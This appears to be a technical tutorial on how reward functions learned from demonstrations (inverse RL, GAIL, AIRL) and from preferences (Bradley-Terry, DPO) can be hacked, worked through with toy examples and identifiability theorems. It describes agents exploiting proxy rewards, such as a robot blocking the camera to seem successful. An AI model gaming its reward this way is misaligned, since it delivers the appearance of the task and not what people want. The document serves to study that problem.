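# Reward Hacking of Reward Functions Learned from Demonstrations and from Preferences

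## Two ways to learn a reward function, and how a learned reward is hacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and the reward function is the rule that assigns it to what the agent does. This rule is easy to write for a board game, where the agent can get one point for a win, but harder to write for driving a car or giving a helpful answer, so researchers often learn it from human data.

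Reward functions are commonly learned from two kinds of data, demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a recording of an expert's behaviour, such as a route driven or an answer written, given as an example of what to do. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A comparison, also called a preference, is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better. Both methods produce a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward that would express what people want. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) includes the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the learned reward function scored this as success.

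### A small task

In a simple example, a household robot has to bring a cup of tea from the kitchen to the sofa. The robot is always in one of four situations, called states: in the kitchen, in the hall, at the sofa, or standing over a spilled cup. An action is something the robot can do in a given state. From the kitchen, it can go through the dry hall, which takes two steps, or straight across a wet floor, which takes one. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each state. The hall route always succeeds, but on the wet floor the robot slips and spills the tea one time in ten. The true reward is 10 for a delivery, −20 for a spill and 0 for everything else, and the task ends with either a delivery or a spill.

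A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and one run of states and actions is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with each reward discounted for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery through the hall returns 9, a safe crossing of the wet floor returns 10 and a slip returns −20. The value of a policy is its average return, so always taking the hall has a value of 9. One crossing in ten ends in a slip, so always crossing has a value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The regret of a policy is the true reward lost by following it instead of the best policy, so always crossing has a regret of 9 − 7 = 2.

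A Markov decision process, the standard formal setting of reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount and a reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation in these terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward is the only part missing, and it has to come from data.

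### From demonstrations to a reward

Inferring what an expert wants from what the expert does requires an assumption about how the expert chooses actions. The simplest assumption is that the expert always takes an optimal action, but a single careless step contradicts it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) considers this assumption and two noisy alternatives. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes an action with a probability that grows exponentially with how good the action is, assuming all later actions are optimal. A maximum causal entropy (MCE) expert maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness in its own actions, so unlike the Boltzmann-rational expert, it accounts for the randomness of its future actions.

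The MCE model is the popular one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the bonus lets the method treat poor actions as random mistakes, so no demonstration is impossible under the model. With a bonus weight of one, an MCE expert in the tea task goes through the hall with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁷), or about 88%, and otherwise crosses the wet floor.

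Maximum causal entropy IRL differs from the older maximum entropy IRL when outcomes depend partly on chance. The older version weights whole trajectories by their return, as if the expert could choose good luck for a small penalty, though no policy can control luck. In the tea task, it predicts that the expert crosses the wet floor 71% of the time, because a lucky crossing has the highest return of all. The causal version makes each action depend only on what the expert could know at that moment. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) builds on the causal version.

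Given a model of the expert, the learner infers the reward iteratively. Suppose it describes a trajectory by two features, deliveries and spills, and looks for a weight on each.

1. Start with a guess, say zero for both weights.
2. Compute the policy that the expert model predicts under this reward. Under zero weights the predicted expert tosses a coin between the two routes.
3. Compare the discounted feature counts of this policy with those of the real expert.
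4. Raise the weight of whatever the expert produces more often than the policy does, lower the weight of whatever it produces less often, and go back to step 2.

In symbols, with φ for the features, θ for their weights, γ for the discount factor and α for a step size, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

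Gleave and Toyer show that these steps also move towards the reward function under which the demonstrations are most probable. Learning can therefore be treated as maximizing that probability, which allows a neural network to replace the weighted features.

In the tea task, the expert spills in about 1.2% of runs and the coin-tossing policy in 5%, so the weight on spills falls until it reaches its true value of −20, where the predicted policy crosses the wet floor as often as the expert. The weight on deliveries stays at zero because both routes average 0.9 deliveries after discounting: the hall always delivers one step late, and the wet floor delivers on time nine times in ten. The loop therefore stops at a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly and punishes spills correctly but gives no value to delivering tea.

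A single observed choice between two routes cannot determine two weights, whatever the numbers, though the matching 0.9s make this example extreme. In general, many reward functions explain the same behaviour, even with unlimited demonstrations. Researchers call this ambiguity, or partial identifiability.

### A classifier as the reward

Step 2 of the loop takes a lot of computation because it solves a whole reinforcement learning problem for every small change of the reward. To find a way around this, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied the policy that the process finally produces. They proved that if the reward may be any function of state and action, and the fit is not regularized, then a policy trained on the finished MCE reward reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, visiting every combination of state and action as often as the expert does.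 The learned reward is then only a means of matching the expert, so a method can try to match the expert directly.

Their method, known as GAIL, trains a classifier (the discriminator) alongside the policy. In each round, GAIL runs the current policy in the environment, trains the classifier for one step to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, and updates the policy slightly towards pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert. The classifier outputs D(s,a), its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) lists several rewards that researchers have built from D, including −log(1 − D), log D, and log D − log(1 − D).

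This method works well for copying an expert. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks with known true rewards, and on the harder ones the policy almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. The method is much less effective for finding out what the expert wants. If training succeeds completely, the classifier can no longer tell the policy from the expert, and it outputs ½ wherever they go. A reward computed from that output is constant there and would teach a new policy nothing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) adds that the expert's own trajectories are not guaranteed to be optimal under the classifier's reward.

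A variant called adversarial IRL (AIRL) gives the classifier a special form so that something usable remains:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of the action and f is the function to be learned. When the output settles at ½, f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. In the kitchen that would be −0.13 for the hall and −2.13 for the wet floor. The gap of 2 is right, and it ranks the actions within the kitchen correctly, yet f holds the expert's choices in this one house and leaves open which outcomes made them good.

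Even a good score for the trained policy is weak evidence that the learned reward is right. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while log D is always negative, which encourages it to finish early. In many benchmark tasks the episode ends when a simulated robot falls over, so an agent can do well mostly by being rewarded for lasting longer. Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, found that the positive reward did far better on such tasks. Its lead vanished once they also learned a reward for the time after an episode ends. They attribute the advantage largely to the reward's sign rather than to imitation. Gleave and Toyer cite earlier work in which a fixed positive reward per step was enough to produce competent-looking behaviour in Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, without any reward learning.

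### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons, a person is shown two recordings of a robot, or two answers to the same question, and marks the better one. According to Sun and van der Schaar, the practical reason to use comparisons with language models is that people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In other settings, demonstrations can be easier to collect. Carmakers can log their customers' driving at almost no cost, and Gleave and Toyer count the mental effort of answering queries as a drawback of comparisons.

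Here too the method needs a model of the person. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer grows with the difference in reward. For a question x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻,

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a coin toss, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. This is the same noise that the MCE expert shows between the two routes. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a reward model, typically a neural network, to minimise the loss

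$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Only differences enter the loss, so adding the same amount to every answer to a question changes nothing.

Suppose a person compares recordings of the tea robot by their returns. A lucky crossing (10) beats a delivery through the hall (9) about 73% of the time, and this preference for speed depends on how much a delivery is worth, which the demonstrations left open. With enough such pairs, and enough pairs that include a spill, the fit recovers both weights. But suppose the person judged only a few recordings, none of which showed a spill. The fit then gives deliveries a weight of 10 and leaves the weight on spills at its starting value of zero. Under this proxy both routes are worth 9, and the robot has no reason to keep off the wet floor. The fault lies in the data's coverage, meaning how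 well the data represent the behaviours that the optimised policy will produce.

Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning optimises a policy against it. With language models the usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the optimised policy has moved from its starting policy, π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model had some training. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption but fits the policy to the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model.

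### Frozen and co-trained rewards

The two routes use different data, and they usually also differ in when the reward stops changing. The IRL loop and GAIL both learn a co-trained reward, updating it each round against the current policy's behaviour. In the standard pipeline for language models, as Sun and van der Schaar describe it, developers fit the reward model to the comparisons and then freeze it before optimising the policy.

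The difference appears when a policy finds a behaviour that the proxy overrates, as tends to happen under hard optimisation. In GAIL, the next round of classifier training includes that behaviour among the non-expert examples, so its score drops, whereas under a frozen reward its score stays high. But the co-trained classifier also penalises every departure from the expert, including improvements.

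The usual choice between freezing a learned reward and continuing to update it probably depends on how much human labor the new labels require. The label "not from the expert" can be applied automatically to any trajectory the learner's own policy produced, whereas a new comparison needs a person. Either kind of data allows either choice. An engineer can freeze a finished IRL reward and train a new policy on it. By Ho and Ermon's theorem, the new policy will match the expert if the environment is the same, the randomness bonus is still in place and the IRL problem has been solved exactly. A developer learning from preferences can keep collecting comparisons on what the current policy produces. Sun and van der Schaar mention iterative DPO as an online method of this sort, with the reward implicit in the policy.

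| Data | Reward frozen | Reward co-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | New policy trained on a finished IRL reward | MCE IRL loop, GAIL, AIRL |
| Comparisons | Reward model fitted once, then optimised with a KL penalty | Fresh comparisons on the current policy's behaviour, iterative DPO |

An experiment that compares a co-trained reward learned from demonstrations with a frozen reward learned from comparisons changes both the kind of data and the training procedure. If only one policy hacks its reward, the cause may be the training procedure rather than the kind of data.

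### When a proxy is hackable

The formal definition of hacking comes from the 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues. Let J₁ and J₂ be the values of a policy under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other, and unhackable otherwise.

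The tea robot now has a third option. It can leave the cup on the kitchen counter, which ends the task with a reward of zero. The two proxies above compare with the true reward as follows.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy from demonstrations | Proxy from comparisons without spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the hall | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Cross the wet floor | 7 | −2 | 9 |
| Leave the tea | 0 | 0 | 0 |

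The proxy learned from demonstrations is hackable. If the robot switches from crossing the floor to leaving the tea, its proxy reward rises by 2 but its true reward falls by 7. The same proxy ranked every policy correctly when the robot had only two routes to choose from, so it became hackable when the robot gained an option that the expert never had.

The proxy from comparisons is also hackable, because policies can mix their actions. It ties two of the three original policies but never reverses their true order. A robot that takes the hall 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the tea has a value of 8.55 under both rewards. Switching from that mixture to always crossing raises the proxy reward to 9 but lowers the true reward to 7.

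Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy can be hacked. A reward is trivial if all policies have the same value under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. In any finite environment, over the full set of policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If policies are points in a space of these visit counts, each reward has one direction in which value increases fastest. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that are close to optimal, or close to deterministic, does not help, because those sets still leave room for a step in any direction.

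The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, where non-trivial unhackable pairs that are not equivalent always exist. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen of equal worth. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

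So a learned reward would have to rank every policy exactly right to avoid being hacked, and no method with finite data can be expected to achieve that. The paper applies this conclusion to both reward models and inverse reinforcement learning, and recommends using a learned reward to help train a policy that people check before deploying.

The theorem is of little use for choosing between demonstrations and comparisons, because hackability is a yes-or-no property and proxies learned from either are nearly always hackable. It doesn't measure how much true reward a hack loses or how likely training is to arrive at one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the tea task, a policy optimal under the proxy from demonstrations may leave the tea in the kitchen, with a regret of 9, and one optimal under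 the proxy from comparisons may cross the wet floor, with a regret of 2. If the true penalty for a spill were −200 instead of −20, crossing would have a regret of 20, while leaving the tea would still have a regret of 9.

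## Proofs about what unlimited data would reveal

The tea robot's reward learned from comparisons ignored spills, which more recordings would have corrected. Its reward learned from demonstrations gave no value to delivering tea, and no amount of further recording of the same expert in the same house would have changed that.

A proof that assumes unlimited data can isolate the gaps that more data would never close. Skalse and colleagues do this for most common data sources in their 2023 paper on partial identifiability. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that people act and choose exactly as the learning method supposes. Their results are therefore upper limits on what a method can learn. A real method will learn less, because its data are limited and people don't behave exactly as it supposes, unless it adds assumptions about the reward itself.

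### Groups of rewards that no data can separate

The framework treats a data source as a function f. Its input is a reward function R, and its output is what unlimited data from that source would show, such as the exact probability of each of the expert's actions. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), both reward functions produce identical data, and no method can determine from that data which one is true. The function f therefore sorts all reward functions into groups, and a method can at best find the group that contains the true one. Which member of the group it returns depends on details of the algorithm, such as the starting values of a neural network.

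A use of the learned reward is a function too. The most common one, g, takes a reward and returns a policy that is optimal under it. If every member of the group leads to the same policy, it does not matter which member the method found. In symbols, a use g tolerates the ambiguity of a source f if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

Anything calculated from other information leaves the reward function at least as ambiguous as that information does. For example, the optimal policy can be calculated from the value of every action, so reward functions that produce the same action values also produce the same optimal policy.

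To describe a group, Skalse and colleagues list the changes that turn one member into another. The best known is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with zero for states where the task has ended, and changes the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where s′ is the state that follows. The agent pays the potential of each state it leaves and collects the discounted potential of the state it enters. Over a whole trajectory these payments cancel except for the very first, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Nothing the agent does afterwards can alter that amount.

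The other important change is successor-state redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

This also allows any change to the reward of an outcome that never happens, because that outcome has no weight in the average.

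### What an expert's choices reveal

In one example, an agent chooses once between "safe" and "risky", and then the task ends. Safe always gives a reward of 1. Risky gives 3 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses, with an even chance of each. Risky has an average reward of 1.5, so it is the better choice, and choosing safe has a regret of 0.5. The learner knows the odds and has to find the rewards for choosing safe, for winning and for losing.

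A perfect expert always chooses risky. From this the learner can conclude only that

$$\tfrac12\,(r_{\text{win}} + r_{\text{lose}}) > r_{\text{safe}}.$$

Countless rewards satisfy this inequality, but risky is the best choice under all of them. In general, an optimal policy reveals which actions are best in each state and nothing else. Formally, R₂ fits the behaviour of an expert who is optimal under R₁ if some function Ψ satisfies

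$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the value of a state under the new reward. The expert's actions achieve that value and all others fall short of it.

This result assumes that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Skalse and colleagues credit this well-known example to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. With the assumption, the zero reward no longer fits, since an expert with that reward would sometimes have chosen safe. Real experts may break the assumption by always taking the same one of two equally good routes out of habit. The learner will then think the neglected route is worse than it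 is, but this matters little for finding a good policy, because the learner will not mistake a bad route for a good one.

Recordings of a perfect expert also leave the reward uncertain in states the expert never visits. A perfect driver, for example, never shows how to recover from a skid. The reward in unvisited states can be almost anything, as long as it does not make going there worthwhile. This does not harm a new policy that starts where the expert started, but a policy that starts in the middle of a skid has no guidance.

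A noisy expert reveals more than a perfect one. Both the Boltzmann-rational expert and the MCE expert choose risky with probability σ(1.5 − 1), or 62%, if the noise has a strength of one. The learner can turn this formula round and recover the difference in value, log(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.5. It now has an equation in place of an inequality:

$$\tfrac12\,(r_{\text{win}} + r_{\text{lose}}) - r_{\text{safe}} = 0.5.$$

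Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment, the policy of either noisy expert determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor-state redistribution.

1. The expert's action probabilities are a softmax of the action values, meaning that each probability is proportional to the exponential of the value of taking that action and then continuing as the expert would, randomness bonus included.
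2. A softmax stays the same if all the values in a state rise by the same amount, and it changes under any other adjustment. The policy therefore fixes the action values up to one constant per state.
3. Potential shaping produces exactly these shifts by a constant.
4. For a given set of action values, the only freedom left in the reward is redistribution, because the values depend on the reward only through its average over outcomes.

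Unlimited recordings of a noisy expert are almost as informative as the expert's policy itself. The expert eventually tries every action, so the recordings leave out only what the policy does in states that can't be reached from the starting state.

The noise is useful because how often the expert errs depends on how much the options differ in value. An expert who picked at random one time in ten, whatever the options were worth, would reveal no more than a perfect expert. Even with useful noise, the example has one equation and three unknowns. Potential shaping can add the same amount to all three payoffs, and redistribution can move reward between winning and losing. A reward function that assigns 0 to winning and 3 to losing fits the demonstrations exactly as well as the true one.

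### What comparisons reveal

Now suppose that people compare recordings of the three outcomes, with noise that follows the Bradley-Terry model. They prefer a win to the safe payoff 88% of the time and the safe payoff to a loss 73% of the time. From these shares the learner can calculate that a win is worth 2 more than the safe payoff, which is worth 1 more than a loss. These differences determine the three payoffs up to a constant added to all of them.

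The general result for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories is similar. The comparisons cannot determine the rewards of transitions that no trajectory from a starting state can reach, and they cannot rule out potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. Such shaping adds the same constant to every return, and knowing every trajectory's exact return would reveal only that constant in addition.

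Comparisons of fragments can remove even that, if people may compare fragments of any length. A fragment with no steps has a return of zero, so the probability P of preferring a single step to no step at all gives the step's reward directly:

$$R(s,a,s') = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Only the rewards of impossible transitions then remain undetermined. This is the strongest identification result in the paper, but few researchers would ask a person whether one step of a robot's movement is better than nothing.

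However, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that comparing fragments of equal length by summed reward can fail to identify a reward equivalent to the true one when trajectories can differ in length. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of −1 for every step until it leaves. Any two fragments of equal length from inside the maze have the same summed reward, so they tie, and they would also tie if every step gave +1. The best policy under the true reward is to leave as fast as possible, but under the other reward it is to stay for ever.

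People who never make mistakes provide worse comparisons than people who sometimes do. They always prefer winning to safe and safe to losing, so the learner can infer the order of the three payoffs but not the distances between them. Payoffs of 0 for losing, 1 for safe and 1.5 for winning fit this order. Under these payoffs risky is worth 0.75 on average, so a policy optimised on them chooses safe and has a regret of 0.5. A demonstration of the best choice would have prevented this error by showing that the gamble is worth taking.

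Noise in people's answers helps because it reveals how much better one outcome is than another. Under the mistaken payoffs, people would prefer a win to the safe payoff 62% of the time instead of 88%, and enough answers would expose the difference. An agent needs to know how much better one outcome is whenever chance affects the result, because it has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. In a deterministic environment, it only needs to know how the trajectories rank, because it can choose the action that leads to the best one.

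How much an order reveals about the rewards depends on the task. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the order, so noiseless comparisons can never determine the scale. In some tasks, including the safe and risky one, they also allow any change that preserves the order of single rewards and keeps zero at zero. In others, comparing sums of rewards over time can also determine the ratio between rewards. Skalse and colleagues give the example of one state with two actions, one worth 1 and the other 1 + γ. Taking the larger reward once ties exactly with taking the smaller one twice, since the second reward is discounted by γ. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, leaving only their scale unknown.

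| Data | Theorem | What unlimited data leave open | What the learner knows in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | 3.2, 3.6 | Any change that keeps the best actions in the states visited | Risky beats safe on average |
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE expert | 3.3 | Potential shaping, redistribution | Risky beats safe by 0.5 on average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | 3.9 | Shaping with equal potential at all starts, unreachable transitions | Win − safe = 2, safe − lose = 1 |
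| Noisy comparisons of fragments | 3.8 | Impossible transitions | Win = 3, safe = 1, lose = 0 |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | 3.10 | Impossible transitions and scale, in some tasks all distances | Win > safe > lose = 0 |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | 3.11 | At least scale, shaping with equal potential at all starts, unreachable transitions | Win > safe > lose |

The results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. They also require many answers for every pair, so that the learner knows each answer's probability precisely. If the strength of the noise is unknown, the scale of the reward becomes ambiguous again, because increasing the scale has the same effect on the answers as reducing the noise. The scale does not affect which policy is best.

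### When ambiguity does no harm

If the environment stays the same, most of this ambiguity is harmless because neither potential shaping nor redistribution changes the optimal policy. Unlimited data from a perfect expert, either kind of noisy expert, or noisy comparisons are therefore enough to find a policy that is optimal from the original starting states. Noiseless comparisons are not enough when the environment is partly random.

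The noisy sources support a stronger conclusion, that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under the learned reward as under the true one. This is because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, and redistribution does not change the value of any policy. The two rewards therefore rank all policies identically, so by the 2022 definition of hacking, no amount of optimisation can hack one at the expense of the other.

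A perfect expert's data identify only the best policy and leave the order of the others open. Suppose the agent can also decline to play, which has a true reward of 0.2, and the expert never does so. The data are then consistent with a reward function that ranks declining above safe, as long as it ranks risky above both. An optimiser that finds the best policy will still choose risky. One that doesn't find it might move from safe to declining, which raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often miss the best policy, and suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent.

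If a policy hacks a reward learned from a noisy expert or from noisy comparisons, at least one assumption must have failed: the data were limited, the model of the person was wrong, or the environment changed. The tea robot's reward from demonstrations failed because the option of leaving the tea on the counter changed the environment.

Finding a good policy is also a modest goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes copying a person's behaviour from understanding what the person wants. The learned reward has to match the person's real aims if it is used to understand them, but not if it is only used to copy behaviour.

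### When the environment changes

The noisy expert's choices also fit a reward with the payoffs for winning and losing swapped. With even odds, the swap makes no difference because risky is worth 1.5 either way. If the chance of losing rises to 0.9, risky is truly worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the agent should choose safe and take 1. Under the swapped reward, losing has a payoff of 3, so risky appears to be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A policy optimised on that reward chooses risky and has a regret of 0.7.

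Skalse and colleagues prove that errors of this sort can have any size. Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities during training and τ₂ those in the new environment, and choose any number L(s,a) for each state and action. Theorem 4.2 says that some redistribution R₂ of the true reward, invisible in the training environment, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau_2(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big] = L(s,a) \quad \text{wherever } \tau_1(s,a) \ne \tau_2(s,a).$$

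The proof only has to solve two linear equations. In the example, the average payoff of risky must be 1.5 under the old odds and L under the new ones:

$$0.5\,r_{\text{win}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{lose}} = 1.5, \qquad 0.1\,r_{\text{win}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{lose}} = L.$$

Two different sets of odds give two independent equations, so a solution always exists. To make the risky option appear worth 2.7, the losing payoff must be 3. To make it appear worth 100, the losing payoff must be about 125 and the winning payoff about −122. Both rewards fit the noisy expert's choices perfectly.

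The theorem covers even tiny changes in the odds, but only by allowing enormous rewards. If the chance of losing rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, the losing payoff must be nearly 5,000 for risky to appear worth 100. A learner that knows every payoff lies between 0 and 3 can make only a small error here, because risky is truly worth 1.47 and no allowed redistribution puts it above 1.53. The proof therefore shows that unlimited demonstrations from one environment guarantee nothing in another, but not that a typical learned reward fails after a small change. Testing that requires experiments that train new policies on learned rewards.

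The paper adds that redistribution disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, since reward then cannot be moved between outcomes. But a reward that gives the risky action a flat 1.5 will still give it 1.5 after the odds have changed. The designer could instead make winning and losing separate states, each with its own payoff on leaving, but the expert's choice still depends only on the average of the two payoffs. A potential of 3 on the winning state and −3 on the losing state swaps the payoffs, and it averages to zero under the old odds, so the expert's behaviour at the start does not reveal the swap. Restricting the reward alone is therefore not enough. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes earlier work on transfer that needed conditions on the environment as well as a reward that depends only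 on the state.

Noisy comparisons of outcomes avoid this problem. Comparing wins with losses reveals that a win is worth 3 more than a loss, which remains true whatever the odds. When the odds change, the learner can recalculate the average and will correctly switch to safe. On reachable transitions, the comparisons determine the reward only up to potential shaping, which does not change the best policy under any transition probabilities, provided the discount stays the same.

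This protection covers only transitions that were possible in training. Suppose the new environment adds a third outcome to the gamble, a penalty of 10. No recording from the old environment shows this outcome, so the comparisons don't constrain its reward at all. A learner that happens to assign it a positive reward will seek it out. Showing people simulated recordings of outcomes that the training environment cannot produce would fix this problem.

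Some comparisons allow the same swap as demonstrations, even among familiar outcomes. If people compare two options in general, without seeing how a particular gamble turned out, their answers depend only on averages. The same holds if they judge the quality of a decision instead of its result, as in the regret-based model of comparisons that Knox and colleagues propose. Protecting against a change in the odds requires information about individual outcomes, which comparisons provide only when people judge those outcomes.

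Demonstrations can provide this information too if they come from more than one environment. Let the same noisy expert also choose under the new odds, where risky is worth 0.7 less than safe. The expert now takes the gamble 33% of the time, which gives the learner another equation:

$$0.1\,r_{\text{win}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{lose}} - r_{\text{safe}} = -0.7.$$

Together with the equation from the old odds, this makes a win worth 2 more than the safe option and a loss worth 1 less. Noisy comparisons revealed the same differences. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and others with showing in 2021 that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity of demonstrations. More generally, two data sources with different ambiguities are always less ambiguous together. Within a single environment, however, most of the common sources have similar ambiguities.

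### Language models that write one answer

A language model that writes one answer to a prompt is a simpler case. If the whole answer counts as a single action, nothing random happens after the model chooses it, so there are no outcomes to redistribute reward between. The softmax argument above then applies to what demonstrations reveal.

Assume that the expert is a policy that maximises the true reward minus a KL penalty, the same objective that developers use to train the model. For a prompt x, the best such policy is

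$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where π_ref and β are those of the KL objective, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so unlimited demonstrations determine the reward up to one constant per prompt. Unlimited noisy comparisons between answers to the same prompt also determine the reward up to this constant, because their outcomes depend only on differences in reward.

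Suppose the starting policy gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, while the expert gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. The expert triples the probability of A and halves that of B. With β = 1, the difference in reward is log 3 − log 0.5 = log 6, or about 1.8. People whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model would prefer A to B six times out of seven, and a learner would recover the same difference in reward from that proportion.

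In this setting, ambiguity gives no reason to prefer either kind of data. The undetermined constant for each prompt does not affect which answer is best, but it prevents the learned reward from being used to compare answers to different prompts.

The conditions for this equivalence favour comparisons in practice. To use the formula, the learner must know the starting policy and β. A developer who infers a reward from another developer's tuned model might know both, but a person writing example answers has no published starting policy. If the learner assumes that all answers were equally likely at the start, it will assign high reward to phrasing just because it is common.

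Demonstrations also identify the reward only for answers that the expert gives with nonzero probability. If the starting policy never produces an answer, this expert never produces it either, so demonstrations leave its reward undetermined. With comparisons, a developer can ask people to judge any answer, including a bad one that no expert would write. This difference grows when data is limited, because an expert who writes a terrible answer once in a billion attempts gives the learner almost no information about how terrible it is.

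The derivation covers only a single answer. If the model holds a conversation or uses tools, the outcome also depends on chance events such as a user's reply or the result of a search, so demonstrations again reveal only averages over them.

### Choosing well when the reward stays ambiguous

The test that Skalse and colleagues apply has a yes-or-no answer. If two rewards in a group lead to different policies, the data fail for that use, even if confusing the two would cost almost nothing. Lazzati and Metelli replace the test with a measure of the possible loss. They call the set of rewards that fit the data the feasible set, 𝓡, and define a loss L(r, x) for making choice x when r is the true reward. For a policy, the loss is its regret. According to them, most existing methods take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and optimise it as if it were true. They propose to make the choice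 whose worst possible loss is smallest:

$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; L(r, x).$$

The worst-case loss of this choice measures how uninformative the data are for the intended purpose. If that loss is too large, it shows that the learner needs more data before it acts.

The paper's example has three actions and two possible reward functions. The actions give rewards of 1, 0 and 0 under the first function, and 1 − Δ, 1 and 0 under the second. The best action differs, so the yes-or-no test fails, yet always taking the first action loses at most Δ. The paper recommends an even mixture of the first two actions as better still. This appears to be a slip, because that mixture would lose 0.5 under the first function. By the paper's own rule, the first action should have a probability of 1/(1 + Δ). With Δ = 0.1, that is 91%, and the worst-case loss is about 0.09.

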